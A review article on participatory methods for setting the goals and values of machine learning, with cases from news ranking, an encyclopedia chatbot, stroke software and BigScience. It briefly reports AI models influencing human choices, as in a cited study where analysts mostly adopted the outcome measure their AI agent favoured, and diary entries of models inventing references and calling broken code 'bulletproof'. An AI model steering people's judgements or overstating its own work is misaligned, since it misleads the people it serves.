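# Participatory methods for setting the goals and values of machine learning in healthcare, journalism and other fields

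## What does it mean to ask people for a machine-learning system's goals and values?

Machine learning is a way of making software by fitting it to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Hospitals use it to estimate which patients will get sicker, and news sites use it to choose which story a reader sees first. Someone has to choose the goals of such software, usually the developers and the managers who pay them.

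Participatory methods ask a wider range of people what a system should do. These people are its stakeholders, meaning anyone who builds, uses, pays for or is affected by it. They may meet in a workshop, a standing panel or a citizens' jury, in which a small group of the public hears evidence over several days, deliberates and makes recommendations. Participants usually write a value statement, which sets out the goals and values they want the system to follow. A goal is the real-world result that people want from the system, while a value is something they consider important in how they pursue that goal, such as privacy or accuracy.

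### From a goal to a training target

Suppose the editors of a news site have the goal that readers be informed about a local election. They might also value accuracy in every article and not building a file on each reader's politics.

The developers now need a model to order the front page. A model is, roughly, a formula with many adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers. The developers collect past cases, say ten million times the site showed a reader a headline. For each case they have the facts available at the time (the topic, the hour, what the reader had opened before) and what happened next. The formula uses those facts to predict what happened next. An algorithm compares the prediction with what happened, adjusts the numbers to reduce the error slightly, and repeats this for all the cases.

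This procedure needs a recorded outcome for every case. The site has no record of who became informed, but it does record who clicked, so the developers use clicks as the training target, the measurable quantity that the model learns to predict. Clicks are also a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal nobody can measure directly.

Suppose the trained model gives a celebrity story an 8% chance of a click and a guide to the candidates 3%. The site ranks by predicted clicks, so the celebrity story goes on top. Suppose also that the predictions are exactly right, so of every 1,000 readers who see each headline, 80 open the celebrity story and 30 open the guide. Better data and engineering won't move the guide up, because the model has no error left to correct. The problem is that clicks don't measure how well informed readers are. The developers could switch to the share of readers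 who finish the guide, or to scores on a short quiz about the candidates. Both are probably closer to the goal, but they are proxies too, and the quiz would cost much more to run. Neither protects privacy, which requires a separate limit on what data the site collects.

### Where the value choices sit

The target is the easiest of these choices to see, but the choice of problem comes earlier. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) discusses American universities that predict how large a discount will persuade each applicant to enroll. A university could spend $20,000 on one poor student's full tuition, or it could split the money into discounts for four richer students who pay the rest, which would bring in an extra $240,000 over four years. A model can serve the second plan well, but a university that wanted the most diverse class likely to graduate would have built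 a different model.

The next choice is the target, meaning what the model will predict. An employer who wants "good" sales staff may find charm hard to measure and settle for predicted sales figures. *Machine learning and health need better values* (Ghassemi and Mohamed, 2022) uses a much-cited case from medicine to argue that value choices run through every stage of the work. Designers built an algorithm to pick out patients who needed extra care, and they used past spending as the proxy for need. Its cost predictions looked sound for both Black and White patients, but cost was the wrong target. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score.

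A model can learn the wrong thing from its data even when its target sounds right. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, describe this problem in child welfare, where staff decide which reports of possible neglect to investigate. The staff want to know a child's risk if nobody intervenes, but the records include many children who did better because they got help. A model trained on all the records will rate similar children as low-risk, and so may direct help away from the families who benefit from it most. One remedy is to train only on cases where nobody intervened, which works if the records include all the factors behind the original decisions.

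AI systems now write much of this modelling code, and Zhang and Coston tested whether they handle the problem. Without guidance, none of six earlier language models did so in the child-welfare or healthcare tasks, and five newer ones did so in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of healthcare responses. But when the request plainly described the intervention and the intended use, the newer models got it right nearly every time. Zhang and Coston also cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favour. So stating explicitly what a system is for can change what gets built, and when people don't state it, the software's default may determine the result.

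A trained model typically outputs a probability, and someone must decide how high it has to be before anyone acts. This threshold sets a trade-off between two kinds of error. In child protection, for example, a low threshold leads social workers to investigate many families needlessly, while a high one leads them to miss children in danger. If a needless investigation does harm *F*, missing a child in danger does harm *M*, and correct decisions do no harm, then acting makes sense when the probability is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). Someone who thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm should therefore act above 10%, while someone who thinks they are equally bad should act only above 50%. Statisticians can estimate the probability, but how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm is a moral judgement.

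Passi and Barocas saw a corporate data science team make several of these choices during six months of fieldwork. One of the company's subsidiaries sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan, and it hoped to improve the "quality" of these leads. The team first defined a good lead as one that a particular dealer would finance. Few dealers shared their decisions, so the team turned to credit scores, and then to whether a score exceeded 500, because people in the market believed approval was much more likely above that score. Many scores came only as ranges, and one range, 476–525, straddled the threshold. For leads in that range, the models did slightly better than chance at best, and the company halted the project. The evidence comes from a single company, where Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in other projects. They found that teams negotiate such choices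 as they go and rarely weigh the ethics explicitly.

The last choice is what to do with the system's output. A hospital could use a patient's risk score to offer a nurse's visit, while an insurer could use the same score to raise the patient's premium.

Developers tend to treat most of these as technical matters and leave ethics for a later review of the finished system. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, argue that technical and ethical questions can't be separated so neatly. They discuss software for detecting human trafficking. Developers treat certain features of escort advertisements as warning signs, but some of these also occur in advertisements for consensual sex work. Deciding whether to count such a feature is therefore a question about whom the police end up watching as well as about evidence.

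### Why lists of principles left a gap

Many organisations have tried to guide developers with top-down principles. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, reported that at least 84 initiatives had published high-level principles or values. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, mapped such guidelines and found that they converged on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. They differed on what these words mean, why they matter, whom they concern and how to put them into effect.

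Mittelstadt thinks people agree less than they appear to. They can hold conflicting ideas of fairness, each for good reasons, and the conflict shows only when somebody has to build something. On the news site, fair treatment of candidates could mean equal space for each, space in proportion to their support, or extra space for the least known. All three fit a principle of fairness, but they produce different front pages. Agreement on the principle does not justify any particular rule derived from it, and each step from the principle to a more specific rule needs its own argument.

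Mittelstadt argues that medicine can work from a few broad principles because it has a common aim, the patient's health, and because it has ethics committees, licensing boards and a long record of hard cases that turn those principles into practice. AI development has no equivalent of the patient and few such institutions.

Field-specific statements are meant to supply some of what is missing. People who know local news can argue about a particular election guide and its readers. *The Third Moment of AI Ethics* (2025) describes a similar shift across AI ethics, from principles to practical guidelines and then to tools that fit a particular setting. Mittelstadt's comparison gives some reason to think this will help, since members of one field are more likely to share an aim. But in Do-Ngoc and Carmel's 14 interviews, people working on anti-trafficking systems in policing, business, research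 and survivor support disagreed about what responsible action required, often despite real ethical commitment. Do-Ngoc and Carmel also doubt that principles are ever complete before people apply them. People work out what they mean by a principle while they build, which suggests that a value statement will need revision too.

### Why ask the people concerned?

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) gives two kinds of argument against having a developer, even a thoughtful one, try to fill the gap alone.

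One reason to ask people is instrumental. Participation gives better results because participants know things that developers don't. In the car-finance project, a business analyst pointed out that people have bad credit for thousands of reasons, such as divorce or gambling, that the company had no way to capture. Patients and nurses probably have a lot of similar knowledge.

The other argument is that people who must live with a system have a right to a say in it, whether or not their say improves it. *Participatory Approaches to Machine Learning*, a workshop at the 2020 machine-learning conference ICML, started from the complaint that designers have far more power over a system than the people it affects, who often cannot contest its decisions.

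*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) reviews 56 official guidance documents from 29 organisations. The benefits listed in them include a better understanding of the setting and a rebalancing of decision power. The paper also reports a survey of 130 AI practitioners and interviews with ten, which found that companies involved stakeholders mainly for commercial reasons such as customer value and legal compliance. Most survey respondents came from a paid online panel, so the survey is better evidence that practice differs from the guidance than of how much it differs.

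The two arguments lead to different choices about whom to invite to a meeting. If the purpose is to gather knowledge, the organisers should invite the people who know most, and can stop when they hear nothing new. If the purpose is to respect people's right to take part, they should invite those the system affects most, whether or not they are experts, and the meeting could be worthwhile even if the developers learned nothing.

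### Two traditions behind the methods

Both arguments are older than machine learning. Participatory design, a tradition in which future users help design technology, developed in Scandinavian workplaces in the 1970s. In *News from Nowhere*, Stewart-Halevy traces it to four Norwegian and Swedish metal factories, where work on the effects of automation began in 1970. In 1976 a Swedish law gave unions the right to influence changes in working conditions, and employers then had to negotiate over new computer systems (Göransdotter, 2024).

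Its best-known project, UTOPIA, concerned newspapers. The Nordic Graphic Workers' Union and a group of researchers started it in 1981, when computers were about to replace manual typesetting and page layout. According to Lundin (2005), in *Designing Democracy*, the unions represented some 120,000 printers, typographers and other skilled workers. They feared that employers would buy systems almost anyone could run, and wanted tools that kept the craft in skilled hands.

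The workers had no experience of the machines they were supposed to have opinions about, and they could use many of their skills more easily than they could describe them. So the team built a laser printer out of cardboard and a mouse out of wood, projected slides in place of screens, and had the workers lay out pages as though the equipment were real. In 1983 the project published requirement specifications, which unions used in bargaining with employers. Modern value statements closely resemble these specifications.

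A pilot system ran at the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet*, but in *Co-operative Design*, Bødker, Ehn and colleagues, who were members of the project, rate the experience and the methods above the tool. They also concede that work did not really become more rewarding in those years. Göransdotter adds that the union, by designing tools for experts, in effect shut unskilled workers out of the trade, a criticism that applies well beyond newspapers. The participants had put their own values into the specification, and the people it excluded were not there to object.

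Value-sensitive design, the other source, is a method for identifying stakeholders' values and building them into technology. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning divide the work into conceptual, empirical and technical investigations, and illustrate them with cookies, the small files that websites store in a browser. In the conceptual investigation, the researchers identified disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement as the criteria for informed consent. In a technical investigation, they checked the browsers of 1995–1999 against these criteria and found, for instance, that the browsers still accepted every cookie by default. They then redesigned a browser to show cookies as they arrived. When they evaluated the new design in the empirical investigation, they found a criterion that the conceptual analysis had missed. Consent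 also requires minimal distraction, because people who face constant requests for consent start to answer by rote.

Value-sensitive design also separates direct stakeholders, who use a system or its output, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected without using either. For example, medical records software has often suited doctors and insurers while neglecting the privacy of patients. Value-sensitive design is better than participatory design at identifying indirect stakeholders. It also covers any moral value, whereas participatory design, which began in Scandinavia, grew out of a concern with democracy at work. But it puts less emphasis on who decides. In one of Friedman and colleagues' cases, a city-planning simulator, the research team chose fairness, accountability and democracy as the values the software had to support, then let residents and officials choose measures for their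 own values.

### Three things that go by the name of participation

The word "participation" now covers activities that have little in common. The most widespread is supplying preference data. People click, rate, label or rank, and developers use the results in training. Readers of the invented news site do this every day, probably without thinking of it as participation. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports a more deliberate version, in which a participant trained a model of their own preferences. The model would then vote on their behalf about how to share out resources, for an unspecified time, even if their preferences changed. Preference data can come from millions of people, far more than could attend a meeting. But someone else has usually fixed the options, and the data don't show why people chose as they did.

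Consultation means that developers ask people for their views but make the decisions themselves. The news site might show readers two layouts and ask which they prefer. In most of the 80 research papers that Delgado, Madaio and colleagues reviewed for their 2023 study, stakeholders gave this kind of input on particular details of a design.

When people write a statement together, they can discuss the goal itself. They deliberate, giving reasons and perhaps changing their minds, and agree on the wording. Residents and reporters might write that the front page should help every voter learn, before polling day, who is standing and what each candidate proposes. No amount of click data would produce that sentence, and a developer who took it seriously would need a different training target. The method only works with small groups, because a large one cannot argue a text through. People also don't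 usually arrive with such a sentence ready. The typesetters needed cardboard mock-ups of printers before they could say what they wanted. Much of the work is therefore elicitation, which means drawing out goals and values that people have not yet put into words.

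## How does a workshop produce a written statement?

A value statement has to be precise enough for a developer to use. A Nordic online encyclopedia worked on one in 2025 and 2026 while building a chatbot to answer readers' questions from its articles.

The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns to write from huge amounts of text. The company that makes the model also trains it to write in a certain manner, which carries over to anything built on it. Editors can't read every chatbot answer before it goes out, as they can with an article, so they had to say in advance what a good answer looks like. *Editorial Alignment* (Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues, 2026) describes two workshops in which the editors wrote such a standard. This is a single case, reported by the people who ran it, but they describe each step clearly enough for others to copy.

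### Choosing and preparing the participants

Before the editors met, the project had already decided that the chatbot would answer only from the encyclopedia's own content, hand back questions that didn't belong in an encyclopedia, and prioritize the most relevant material over complete coverage. The editors could decide how the chatbot should write, but not whether it should answer a question at all.

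Enni and colleagues chose editors because they are responsible for the quality of what the encyclopedia publishes and the chatbot threatens their role most directly. Four senior editors came to the first workshop in late 2025. All of them helped train new colleagues, so they had practice explaining the encyclopedia's practices. Three returned for the second workshop in spring 2026, and another senior editor joined them. A project manager attended both workshops, with one researcher at the first and two at the second. No readers took part. Enni and colleagues point out that the early Scandinavian projects with typesetters also largely left readers out, and they don't settle how to include them.

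Recruiting is harder when the participants come from different organisations. *Organising stakeholder workshops in research and innovation* (Nielsen, Bryndum and Bedsted, 2017) describes five two-day workshops on responsible research, each with 15 to 25 people from universities, companies, government and non-profit groups. The organisers telephoned candidates beforehand to judge who would contribute and to find out which questions mattered to them. People who already represented an organisation were the most likely to accept, so the organisers deliberately looked for others. They struggled to recruit politicians and people from industry. Some representatives were reluctant to explore their own views because they thought their job was to speak for their members.

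Participants also need enough background to form an opinion. Nielsen and colleagues spent a lot of time rewriting project documents for people from different fields, and some participants still found the language difficult. Bayer (2026) argues in *Transformatives Lernen durch die Methode „Zukunftswerkstatt“ nach Robert Jungk* that a lecture on the day is not a good substitute, because a workshop should draw on what the participants know. About a week before Bayer's workshops on making schools greener, the pupils had a separate session on the climate crisis. They no longer remembered it well by the day of the workshop, and Bayer had to go over parts of it again.

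Before the second workshop, each of the encyclopedia's editors received 20 real exchanges between users and a public prototype of the chatbot. To prepare, each editor picked three and edited the chatbot's answers as they would any other text.

### Why editing works better than asking

Enni and colleagues added the editing task because the first workshop had produced nothing specific enough to build. The editors had worried that the chatbot would draw on outdated or contradictory articles, and had found its tone too formal for the site's mostly young and non-academic readers. They made sensible proposals, such as filtering the sources and changing the tone. They clearly had an idea of the right tone, but nobody could turn it into an instruction that would work without an editor checking every answer.

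The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this sort of knowledge tacit, meaning that people use it reliably but cannot fully put it into words. For example, most people can hear that a sentence in their first language is ungrammatical, but few can state the rule it breaks. Similarly, an experienced editor may see at once that a paragraph is wrong for the encyclopedia, even if they could not have named the principle beforehand. Donald Schön, who studied how professionals think, likewise argued that their expertise lies more in how they act and reflect on what they are doing than in applying explicit rules.

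Asking people directly what they value is risky. Enni and colleagues expect the answers to be either official policy or a rationalisation. An editor would probably say "accuracy", the other editors would agree, and the developers would learn very little. But when an editor has just deleted a sentence, the others can ask why.

Colleagues share tacit knowledge and change it as they work together. That is a good reason to have the editors discuss their edits as a group, rather than collect the edits by email and look for patterns.

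### From edits to a list

At the second workshop, each editor presented three edited answers and explained the changes. After each presentation, the group named the values, good practices and limits that seemed to lie behind the changes and added them to a shared list. At this stage, the group wanted as many entries as possible, even contradictory ones.

One answer, about a dialect, did not explain its central terms. Another, about a form of neurodivergence, was true throughout but left out context that would have kept it from reinforcing a common prejudice. In another case, a user asked for train times between two stations, and the chatbot described the stations' geography and history before mentioning that an encyclopedia was a poor place to ask. The editors decided that an answer should begin with its conclusion, even when the conclusion is that the reader should look elsewhere.

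These examples conflict. The editors wanted answers that suited people who don't like long texts, but one of them also said that the neurodivergence answer would have to be longer. After the presentations, the group went through the list to resolve such contradictions by discussion. If they couldn't agree, they were supposed to write down which entry takes priority in which circumstances. The finished rules call for a summary at the top and the detail below it, so that people who want a short answer can stop early and others can read on for context.

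Rearranging the page can't resolve every conflict, and some organisers don't press for agreement at all. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) reports a workshop on desirable futures for AI that deliberately avoided seeking consensus, on the grounds that pressure to agree can silence minority views. This suits a workshop meant to collect visions. The encyclopedia was building a single chatbot, so it had to decide whether the chatbot would address the reader as "you".

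### Testing the list on unsuitable answers

Once the list had settled, the researchers showed the editors four answers designed to be unsuitable. They had told Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, to write each one in a different style. One was plain and factual, one told a story in the style of popular science, one addressed middle-school pupils as a peer would, and one imitated a social media post, with emojis. The researchers wanted the answers to violate assumptions they had noticed the editors sharing in the first workshop.

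The group edited these answers together, with the extra restriction that an entry in the list had to support every edit. If an edit seemed necessary but no entry supported it, they had to change the list.

Suppose an editor strikes out the first sentence of an answer, "You've probably wondered why the sea is salty." So far the group has listed brevity, context and clear terms as criteria. The sentence is short and clear, so nothing on the list justifies removing it. The group has to decide whether the editor is acting on personal taste or the list is incomplete. If they all want the sentence gone, they have to write down what is wrong with it, perhaps that the writer presumes to know what the reader has been thinking.

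The editors agreed that the four answers gave the right information in the right amount, but that "the tone is off somehow", as one of them put it. They rejected anything that seemed condescending or chatty, along with storytelling and figurative language. They also objected to "I" and "you", which most chatbots use constantly. One editor said that a writer who tries to "crawl into the reader's head" is on shaky ground.

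Style had come up in the first workshop and the first half of the second, but none of these limits had, probably because the prototype had mostly copied the formal tone of the articles and so rarely did what the editors would have forbidden. People don't usually think to prohibit what nobody around them does. The editors had also complained that the prototype's language was too difficult. A developer could easily have taken this as a request for a friendlier voice, but when the editors saw one, they realized they didn't want it.

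Enni and colleagues conclude that deliberately unsuitable text draws out tacit knowledge that discussion misses. This is plausible, and the exercise is easy to repeat elsewhere. But they had no comparison group, and the editors had also spent longer on the problem by that stage, which may explain the result.

### The finished standard

Finally, the group ranked the points by how valuable they were and how much effort they would take to implement. The resulting standard has five values. An answer should respect the reader's time, provide context, present its content in a way that teaches, avoid talking down to anyone and keep a neutral tone.

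Twelve rules put these values into practice. This is operationalisation, which means turning a value into a rule, requirement or measurement that someone can check. The rules include "open with a lead paragraph that summarizes the answer and key points", "define essential concepts" and "avoid making assumptions about the reader". It is easy to check whether an answer opens with a summary, but two editors might well disagree about whether it makes assumptions about the reader.

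The first result was a new output format, which the editors considered important and which was feasible with existing techniques. The new answers are impersonal and in the third person, unlike the prototype's conversational ones. Each begins with a summary paragraph, followed by an optional passage on how the chatbot interpreted the question and a longer section for readers who want detail. A user who asks about trains should now learn in the opening lines that the chatbot can't help.

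The standard came out closer to the encyclopedia's rules for ordinary articles than Enni and colleagues had expected, and it excludes much of what people associate with a chatbot. They take this as evidence that the method reached the institution's real values and not just socially desirable generalities. It may also show that four senior editors like the way they already write. One of them said it was fine for an encyclopedia to make its readers do some work, but no readers were present to respond. Enni and colleagues report no test of the new answers on readers, so the study provides good evidence of what the editors wanted but little evidence of whether the chatbot now serves its users better.

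They call the standard a living document and propose that the editors meet regularly to review the chatbot's recent answers, to check that it follows the standard and to find problems the standard doesn't cover. For now, management can override the standard without asking the editors.

### Other places to start

The editors had a working prototype to criticise. Many groups have no prototype, and others have used a system for months without recording what went wrong.

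A Future Workshop needs no system, and the encyclopedia used this format for its first workshop. Robert Jungk, a writer who campaigned against nuclear technology, developed the format in the 1970s. According to Bayer, Jungk had noticed that people in the anti-nuclear movement often got no further than criticism. He had also been impressed by Danilo Dolci, a social reformer who asked ordinary Sicilians in the 1950s what a good life would be for them. A thorough Future Workshop lasts about a day, with two moderators and at most 20 to 25 participants.

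The workshop begins with a critique phase, in which participants list everything wrong with the present situation. Each participant gets a few votes to spread over the complaints, and the group keeps the two to four problems with the most votes. In the vision phase, they turn each problem into its opposite and imagine a world in which that is true. Participedia's *Future Workshop* (2017) suggests doing this through role play, paintings or fairy tales. Participants save practical objections for the implementation phase, when they ask which ideas are feasible, choose one and plan who will do what and when.

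Turning a complaint into its opposite is a quick way to find a goal. "Teenagers can't follow the answers" becomes "every teenager can follow the answers", which a group could put in a value statement almost unchanged. At the encyclopedia, the method produced a direction for the project but no usable rules about style. Bayer, who works at the library named after Jungk, thinks highly of the method but concedes that the evidence for its effect on how people learn still comes from moderators' experience, not scientific studies.

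When people already use a system, they can keep a diary of its failures. Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, recruited 12 academics, most of whom used language models as research assistants. For two weeks before a three-hour workshop, they noted moments when a response "didn't quite fit the situation". They recorded what they had been trying to do, where the response went wrong, what they did about it and how things ended. In the workshop, groups of three discussed two entries from each member, moving from what had happened to why it mattered and then to what value had been at stake.

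One participant had asked a model what to do if interviewees became distressed. Its answer was that a study of lived experience should include people in the middle of a mental health crisis, since leaving them out would mean avoiding certain experiences. This advice was ethically doubtful, and it presumably mattered because following it could hurt someone. The value at stake is something like care for the people in the study. The participant's group later wrote that it wanted a model that would let its members "work with vulnerable groups carefully and responsibly".

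Few of the diary entries mentioned a value by name. They described problems such as invented references, or code that didn't run properly despite being called "bulletproof" in the model's output. In one entry, a broad question about movements against slavery had returned mostly American material. Participants often found it hard to identify a value from such an event, and a few had no misalignment to report. The participants came from the researchers' own academic networks, so the study shows that the exercise can work with people used to analysing their own thinking. Other groups might need more help or a different form of exercise. The medical project VALIDATE, for instance, used storytelling as a step towards measurable requirements.

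In diaries and Future Workshops, participants come up with the values themselves. In *Value Cards*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2020) supply the values and have people argue about them. Their toolkit is for teaching computer science students, and it uses the example of software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Eight model cards describe alternative versions of the software. One version wrongly flags only 10.1% of the people who would not reoffend, but it misses 65.2% of those who would. It wrongly flags 15.1% of African American defendants who would not reoffend, compared with 5.7% of their White counterparts.

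Each player in a team of four takes a role from a persona card. The judge wants accuracy, the defendant fears being wrongly flagged, the community member fears that the software will miss someone dangerous, and the fairness advocate wants smaller differences between the two racial groups. Checklist cards then prompt the team to consider who else the software affects and how badly. The team discusses the options and writes a short proposal recommending one version, or explains why it can't agree.

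The cards work well for showing that every option fails somebody, which is easy to forget when people list values in the abstract. In a class at Carnegie Mellon University, ten of 14 teams agreed on a model, and students' average score on a quiz about the error measures rose from 68% to 84%. But the exercise can't show what defendants value, because Shen and colleagues wrote the defendant's values on the card beforehand. A real defendant might object to any prediction. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the roles are simplified and suggest that future participants write their own roles.

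### Finding values in existing documents

A group can look for its values in the plans it has already made. Jernite, Rogers and colleagues (2022) did this in *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology*, as part of BigScience, a year-long project in which more than 1,000 people from 60 countries worked on an openly available language model. Their working group had to decide how to manage the text that would train the model, and how to respect the rights of the people who wrote it or appear in it. They reasoned that everyone had joined with existing values, so their planning documents must already contain some.

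One of the group's leaders put the documents and notes in chronological order and highlighted every value mentioned in them, such as geographical diversity. The leader also wrote provisional labels beside passages that seemed to imply a value, such as "inclusion" beside notes that warned against data that would give a reductive picture of certain populations.

About ten people then discussed the marked passages. They asked what ideas were behind each one, what they ought to do about it and which parts they didn't understand. As they talked, they wrote definitions on a shared page. They settled the names last, sometimes changing a label or splitting a value in two. "Inclusion" became "representativeness", which they defined as capturing the full diversity of human language use.

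Writing the definition before the name was a sensible way to guard against the problem Mittelstadt warned of, in which people agree on a word but not on what it means. The definitions changed considerably between the group's drafts. "Licensing and attribution" began as a duty to follow the licence attached to each text. In the next draft it was a right belonging to the people represented in the data, and a later draft had a separate column for the parties concerned. Rewording the duty as a right has practical consequences, because the holder of a right can complain when someone ignores it.

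The weakness of this route is that a handful of people, mainly the group's three leaders, wrote the documents. Jernite and colleagues knew that people who write a standard tend to put their own interests first. Discussion in the wider project corrected some of this bias. Participants with ties to Africa and South-East Asia, in particular, warned that completely open data can be exploitative, and the final list includes a right to share in the benefits of one's language and data.

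The group also compared its list with international human rights documents, which supported several of the values, including privacy. But the group doubted that any small set of such documents could represent every culture, so it added two values about the process. One is that local expressions of values take precedence in local decisions. The other is that the values and definitions should change in response to the needs and feedback of the people involved.

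The final list has eight values. The group wanted a basic set within two months, before more people joined. The group later grew from about ten members to more than 50, and newcomers learned the values when they arrived. Most members therefore worked under a statement that others had drafted, although the clause on revision gave them grounds to revise it.

### How much does the facilitator decide?

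The people who run these exercises can shape the result without giving an opinion. At the encyclopedia, all four unsuitable answers were plainer, chattier or more playful than an encyclopedia article, and none was denser or more academic. They could show where the editors thought informality went too far, but not where they thought formality did. The chatbot's standard does include rules against jargon and an academic register, but those came from the real answers. If the four answers had been pompous instead, the same editors might have written more rules of that kind and fewer against friendliness.

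A form can have a similar effect. Arzberger and colleagues had each group state its goal by completing a sentence that began "We want an LLM [large language model] that lets us". Groups could not use that sentence to say they would rather not have an LLM. Later in the workshops, several groups treated not using the model as a legitimate choice.

Shen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they gave different teams different cards. Afterwards the students rated, on a scale up to 7, how well they understood the perspectives of judges, defendants and the others. The average was 5.8 with the model cards alone and 6.3 when teams also had both the personas and the checklist. Adding only the checklist gave the lowest score, 5.0, possibly because those teams focused on the checklist instead of the people. In three of the four teams that had both the personas and the checklist, nobody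 referred to the checklist. Several students said the role made them more stubborn. Each version had only three or four teams and the students were rating themselves, so the exact scores don't mean much. The results do suggest that materials meant to help a discussion can also displace part of it.

Facilitators also influence a discussion by deciding when to speak. According to sowi-online's *Zukunftswerkstatt*, the moderator of a Future Workshop should encourage and organise without steering the group or acting all-knowing. This is hard on a tight schedule, and Bayer admits that moderators sometimes have to cut off a stimulating debate to get through all three phases. Nielsen and colleagues disagreed among themselves about whether to interrupt heated arguments. When the facilitator stayed out, the participants returned to the subject on their own. The evaluations included complaints about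 both too little steering and too much.

Organisers have several ways to limit their own influence. Arzberger and colleagues gave participants a definition of a value but no list of values, to avoid suggesting any. People struggle more without a list, as these participants did. The encyclopedia's editors chose which answers to edit, although only from the 20 they had been given. The rule that every edit needs a basis in the list also helps, because the group must write down its reasons where everyone can challenge them.

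Good records are another safeguard. In the workshops that Nielsen and colleagues ran, participants wrote their own summaries on flip charts while an organiser at each table took separate notes. This was meant to keep any point from getting lost, but two records also make it possible to check whether the final report reflects what people said. Nielsen and colleagues recommend recording disagreements as well as agreements. Enni and colleagues sent their notes and summaries to everyone who had attended. BigScience made its working documents public, so outsiders can trace how a value was defined.

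None of this shows how different the statement would have been with another facilitator or other examples. Arzberger and colleagues ran the same exercise with four groups and got four different goals, so the format didn't determine the goal. But the groups came from different fields, which may be why their goals differed. To measure the effect of the examples, organisers would have to give similar groups different examples and compare what they write. Shen and colleagues came closest to this, in a study where students chose among models that someone else had built.

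## What have patients, clinicians and the public asked of medical machine learning?

Some organisers in medicine have put questions about goals and values to the staff building a system, who know hospitals and software first-hand. Others have asked members of the public. The answers differ, partly because the organisers set the two groups different tasks.

### From hospital stories to requirements

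VALIDATE is a four-year European project to build software that helps doctors choose a treatment for people who have just had a stroke. *Operationalizing AI ethics in medicine* (Lopez-Ramos, Pluktaite and colleagues, 2025) describes online workshops with 20 of the project's staff in early 2023, a few months after it began.

The staff included neurologists, AI researchers, developers, designers and patient representatives. The organisers divided them into five teams of three to five people, mixed the professions, and tried to keep people from the same organisation apart. Each team met twice, for two hours each time.

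In the first session, participants told stories about ethical problems with technology and medicine, then named the issues in each story. One clinician described a model that could detect cerebral palsy in infants whose doctors had missed it. The clinic didn't use the model because nobody could explain its results and it would not have got through medical device regulation. The clinician thought that not using it was unethical too, since children with the condition would be missed. As with the encyclopedia's editors, discussing a real case raised a concern that participants would probably not have mentioned if asked directly.

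Between the sessions, the facilitators labelled the issues raised in the transcripts. Explainability and epistemic authority (how far doctors trust and defer to the software) each came up 16 times, fairness 12 times, model validity and transparency 11 times each, privacy nine times, and human autonomy and oversight eight times. Two researchers did most of the labelling and did not measure how often they agreed, so small differences in these counts mean little. The teams' own rankings in the second session differed from the counts. Most teams put validity and explainability near the top, but fairness often came fifth or lower.

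Each team then tried to turn its top issue into requirements using Planguage, a format for writing measurable requirements. The writer states what should be true and uses brackets for details the project has yet to settle. The team that chose privacy wrote "All [development materials] are stored according to [practices for privacy]". The facilitators later edited this, adding "with practice enabled before [date]". The project might fill in the brackets with patients' brain scans, encryption and the first of June, and after that date anyone with access could check whether it had complied.

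A team that chose validity wanted patients to do better when their doctors used the tool. It proposed comparing these patients with a control group on the modified Rankin scale, which measures disability after a stroke. In the edited version, the comparison is a randomised trial, and at least "[ratio]" of the patients must have a significantly improved score. This is much more specific than the word "validity", but the published requirement leaves blank the main value judgement, which is how large a benefit would justify using the tool. A statistician would also have to reword the requirement, because statistical significance describes a difference between groups, not an improvement in an individual patient's score.

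Editing can also change what a team asked for. One team wanted explanations in "lay language" so that anyone who received one could protect their own interests. The final list has a very similar requirement but uses "adequate language" instead, which makes it harder to tell when a developer has failed to meet it.

The facilitators also compared the issues with the European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, which have seven broad requirements, including privacy, transparency and accountability. Six issues did not fit: the need for speed, validity, harm to patients, patients' quality of life, giving patients a say in their care, and avoiding lawsuits. Whether some of these fit depends on how one reads the guidelines, which do cover safety. But time pressure is easy to overlook from outside a hospital. One participant recalled a bracelet for tracing patients that never got past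 the prototype stage because activating it took too long.

Validity was the only one of the six that led to draft requirements, because each team had time for just one issue. Participants had used the word to mean several things, including the choice of outcome measure, value for money, and whether the tool worked for the right population. They agreed that validity mattered but not on what it meant. Mittelstadt described the same problem in lists of principles.

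### Who was missing from the stroke workshops

Participants enjoyed telling stories more than drafting requirements. Their average rating of how they felt about the session fell from 3.10 out of 4 to 2.70, and their rating of their own technical and medical knowledge fell from 3.19 to 2.42. Lopez-Ramos and colleagues concluded that Planguage was too complicated for such mixed groups in its current form. This is a serious problem because if participants can't write the requirements, facilitators end up writing them.

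One team mixed senior and junior staff from the same institution. The junior staff spoke less than their leader, and the team produced only fragments of a requirement. Having people think on their own first and then speak in turn might help.

No stroke patients took part, because the project could not overcome the administrative obstacles to paying them and arranging their time. The closest substitute was a representative of a patient organisation, who said the project needed to involve more patients. Staff said that some patients would accept a lower chance of recovery for a better quality of life, but they could only guess how many would, or how much lower a chance they would accept. Lopez-Ramos and colleagues recommend that future projects plan for patient involvement when they apply for grants.

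The workshops show that busy staff can produce a first draft of requirements in four hours each. But the facilitators themselves judged how useful the draft was, and the study does not track whether the requirements were used in the software.

### Accuracy or an explanation?

The clinic with the cerebral palsy model had gone without better detection because it would have come without an explanation. Two citizens' juries in England considered the same kind of choice in February 2019, as van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) report in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*. The juries, with 18 people in Manchester and 18 in Coventry, each spent five days on whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if this makes the systems less accurate.

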